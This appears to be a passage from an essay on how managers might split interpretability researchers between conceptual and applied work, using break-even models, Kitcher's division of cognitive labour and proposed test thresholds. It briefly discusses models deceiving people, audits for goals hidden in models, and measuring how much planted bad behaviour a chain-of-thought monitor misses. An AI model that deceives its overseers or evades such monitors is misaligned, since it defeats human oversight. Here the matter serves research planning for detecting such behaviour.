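Much of the applied work remains usable. Researchers can rerun a network and describe its activations in new units, so they lose the labels but keep the data, and they have a long list of anomalies to start from. But a manager can't correct the error just by moving people to theory, because even a hundred researchers would still need years if each conceptual step depends on the one before.

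Neglecting concepts that the field needs could lead to harm that a better understanding would have prevented. That harm could be much greater than the loss from assigning people to concepts needlessly, which is at most whatever they would have achieved elsewhere. Barez and colleagues rate the search for complete understanding as highly robust to deception by the model, applied work as moderately robust, and automated analysis as weak. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that neglecting concepts would do the most harm if models become good at deceiving people.

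Even so, a small chance that AI is late doesn't justify moving everyone to theory, because the move prevents the loss only if they succeed.

### A break-even calculation

Barez and colleagues advise investors to estimate how much safety a large investment in interpretability would add, compared with other uses of the same money. We can use a simple model to make the same comparison for one year of a researcher's time. The numbers in the model are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

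A researcher-year on concepts is worth a if people need new concepts and AI is late to produce them, and b otherwise. A researcher-year on applied work is worth c either way. If p is the probability that AI is late with concepts people need, conceptual work is the better choice when

p · a + (1 − p) · b > c

which is the same as

p > (c − b) / (a − b)

Let a = 3, b = 0.2 and c = 1. The value of b is above zero because a researcher who duplicates AI's work still becomes a better judge of it. The threshold is 0.8 / 2.8, or 29 per cent, so a manager who thinks AI will probably be early could still be right to choose concepts.

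However, p is the chance that the field will need new concepts multiplied by the chance that, if it does, AI will produce them late. If both chances are 60 per cent, p is 36 per cent and conceptual work is the better choice. If both are 50 per cent, p is 25 per cent and applied work is better.

#### The chance of success

Suppose the researcher's success is worth 10 when AI is late, and failure is worth nothing. Then a is 10 times the chance of success.

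| Chance of success | a | How likely lateness must be |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | more than 17% |
| 30% | 3 | more than 29% |
| 20% | 2 | more than 44% |
| 10% | 1 | 100%, and then only to break even |
| 5% | 0.5 | no probability is high enough |

If conceptual work has a 10 per cent chance of success, it is only as valuable as applied work, even if AI is certain to be late. Supporters of the strategy mostly argue about what AI will be unable to do, but they also need to show that people can do it.

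The chance that AI will be late (p) and the chance that humans will succeed are probably linked. Suppose agents fail a new test of conceptual work, and a manager raises p from 40 to 70 per cent. If the failure is also evidence that the problem is harder than people thought, the chance of human success might fall from 30 to 15 per cent. The expected value of a year on concepts would then drop from 1.32 to 1.11, even though AI looks more likely to be late.

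How the agents fail affects what we should expect from people. An agent that gives up on its ideas too soon has a weakness that a good researcher may not share. But if agents explored thousands of ontologies competently and found none that worked, we should expect less from people too.

People also disagree about c, the value of applied work. If c is 2 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 29 to 64 per cent, and if c is 0.5, it falls to 11 per cent. Two managers with the same forecast for AI could therefore make opposite decisions because one of them thinks monitors and probes prevent more harm.

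### Why a split is usually better

The break-even model values every researcher-year equally, so it assigns everyone to the same kind of work. In practice, the hundredth theorist will usually add less than the first. The philosopher Philip Kitcher studied the consequences in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) by imagining a scientific community that can attack a problem by two methods. Each method's chance of success rises as more people use it, but each additional person raises it by less.

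For example, suppose that 40 scientists can choose between methods A and B, at most one of which can work. The chance that it is A is 60 per cent, and the chance that it is B is 30 per cent. Ten people using the right method have a 50 per cent chance of solving the problem, and every further ten halve the remaining chance of failure. If all 40 use A, the community's chance is

0.6 × (1 − 1/16) = 56 per cent

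With 25 on A and 15 on B, it is

0.6 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 69 per cent

If each scientist chooses the method most likely to work, they will all choose A. Kitcher argued that a desire for credit can improve on this, because a person in a small group has a better chance of being the one who solves the problem. In this example, everyone has the same chance of being that person when about 33 people work on A and 7 on B, and the community then has a 65 per cent chance of solving the problem.

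The SAE craze shows that seeking credit does not always spread researchers across different methods. In Kitcher's model, only the person who solves the problem gets credit, but interpretability researchers can earn it with an interesting result from a popular method. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he is now much less confident that he can predict which techniques will matter, and he wants the field to diversify. Barez and colleagues also favour spreading investment, but across a wider range that includes behavioural tests, monitoring and technical governance.

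#### How far the forecast moves the split

Conceptual and applied work don't compete to answer the same question, but the reasoning is similar if we use value instead of the chance of success. Suppose that there are 100 researchers, and that for every 20 people on one kind of work, the value of adding another there halves. The best split is the one where the next person would be worth the same on either side. With the earlier values of a, b and c for the first person, it looks like this:

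| Probability that AI is late | Value of the first year on concepts | People on concepts | People on applied work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 27 | 73 |
| 11% | 0.5 | 40 | 60 |
| 29% | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 64% | 2 | 60 | 40 |
| 100% | 3 | 66 | 34 |

Moving from complete certainty that AI will be early to complete certainty that it will be late changes the assignments of only 39 people. Two managers with very different forecasts might therefore assign only 10 or 20 people differently.

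This conclusion depends on how fast returns fall. If it took 100 people to halve the value of adding another, everyone should work on concepts once the first year of conceptual work was worth twice as much as a year of applied work. There is little evidence about the true rate. Theorists who read the same papers may soon start to duplicate each other's work, while new models and incidents keep creating applied problems. If returns fall faster for theory, fewer people should do it than the table suggests.

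### Who should move

Researchers differ in their chances of success, so an average can mislead. Imagine a team of ten in which two people have a 50 per cent chance of finding a useful concept and the others have a 5 per cent chance. The average is 14 per cent, which puts the threshold at 67 per cent. A manager who thinks AI has a 40 per cent chance of being late would keep all ten on applied work. But for each of the two best theorists, a year on concepts is worth

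0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 2.12

which is more than twice the value of a year on applied work.

A manager has to know which researchers are suited to conceptual work, and that is hard to judge in a field with so few conceptual successes. Skill at circuit tracing is weak evidence, since a careful experimenter may have no interest in ontology. A manager could learn something about how a person thinks from a trial of a few months, but that would often be too short for the person to produce a concept.

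When senior researchers move, the field also loses their supervision of juniors. Suppose one supervises four juniors and adds 0.5 units to the value of each junior's year. If that researcher moves and stops supervising, the field loses 3 units of applied work instead of 1. With a = 3, the threshold becomes 100 per cent. A senior researcher whose chance of success is twice as high has a = 6 and a threshold of 48 per cent, still well above the original 29 per cent.

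Teams could hire contractors for some of the applied work. One estimate from early 2026 is that consulting firms employ about 1,100 highly technical machine-learning researchers, with a range of roughly 250 to 3,200. In a trial of technical safety work, five of eight firms earned at least a conditional recommendation, though the trial wasn't specific to interpretability. Somebody on the team would still have to brief the contractors and check their work.

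### What it is worth to wait for evidence

A manager doesn't have to settle the question once and for all. Suppose that p is 40 per cent, the other values are as before, and a test in six months will reveal whether AI is going to be late. If people can change jobs without losing time, one researcher's next two years have these expected values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Applied work throughout | 2.00 |
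| Concepts throughout | 2.64 |
| Applied work for six months, then choose | 3.20 |
| Concepts for six months, then choose | 3.36 |

Starting with concepts instead of applied work gains only 0.16, while being able to switch after starting with concepts gains 0.72. Keeping researchers able to switch therefore matters more than where they start. Theorists who regularly trace a circuit or review a batch of labels can return to applied work faster.

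Real tests will be less conclusive than this one. Waiting also does more harm than the table shows if conceptual work has to be done in sequence, because a theorist who starts six months later may finish after the deadline. And someone has to produce the evidence. Tests like the one by Kirgis and colleagues take few resources to run, but grading them takes time from the same scarce experts.

### Observations that should change the split

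Managers should decide in advance which results would make them reassign researchers, because once a plan is under way, almost any result can seem to support it. The observations below are the most informative, and their thresholds are only examples.

- **AI systems rediscover a concept.** If agents that had never read about SAEs came up with something as good in even five attempts out of 100, and a program could pick those out, some theorists should move to applied work. If all the attempts failed, AI would look more likely to be late.
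- **A new ontology wins contests.** Teams with and without it could search for goals that researchers have hidden in a series of models. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he would like to see an open series of such models, each harder to audit than the last. If the new ontology repeatedly led to more goals or faster results than SAEs and simple probes did, more people should work on concepts, because human researchers would have shown that they can find useful ones.
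- **Existing units are good enough.** The same contests could include a team that uses only labels for individual neurons. If it found as many hidden goals as the others, including in the hardest models, the field would have less need for new concepts.
- **Human projects keep failing.** A funder could count how many conceptual projects have produced something that another team uses a year later. If none of 20 had, a success rate above 14 per cent would be unlikely, and most of those researchers should probably do something else.
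- **AI-written explanations contain too many errors.** If experts found more than one serious error per 100 explanations in a random sample, or if agents did badly on networks with known mechanisms, people should return to routine analysis before anyone else leaves it.
- **Written reasoning becomes less informative.** Researchers could plant bad behaviour in models and measure how much of it a monitor misses when it reads only the chain of thought. If the share rose from 10 to 40 per cent, applied work on monitoring activations would become more valuable, and more people should do it.

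Other results shouldn't change anyone's view of how to assign researchers, even if they look relevant. Barez and colleagues report that current tools for reading activations give interpretability agents no clear advantage over agents that only test behaviour. This might be because the tools rely on poor concepts, which would favour more conceptual work, or because behaviour is enough for the tasks in question, which would favour less.

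A new method's loss to simple ones is also hard to interpret. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that if a method will be useful in two years, it is probably doing something useful now, so he is somewhat concerned when it loses to simple baselines. But its supporters can always say that it will catch up next year, which he calls an unfalsifiable position. Both sides of a contest between ontologies therefore need to agree on a deadline before it starts.
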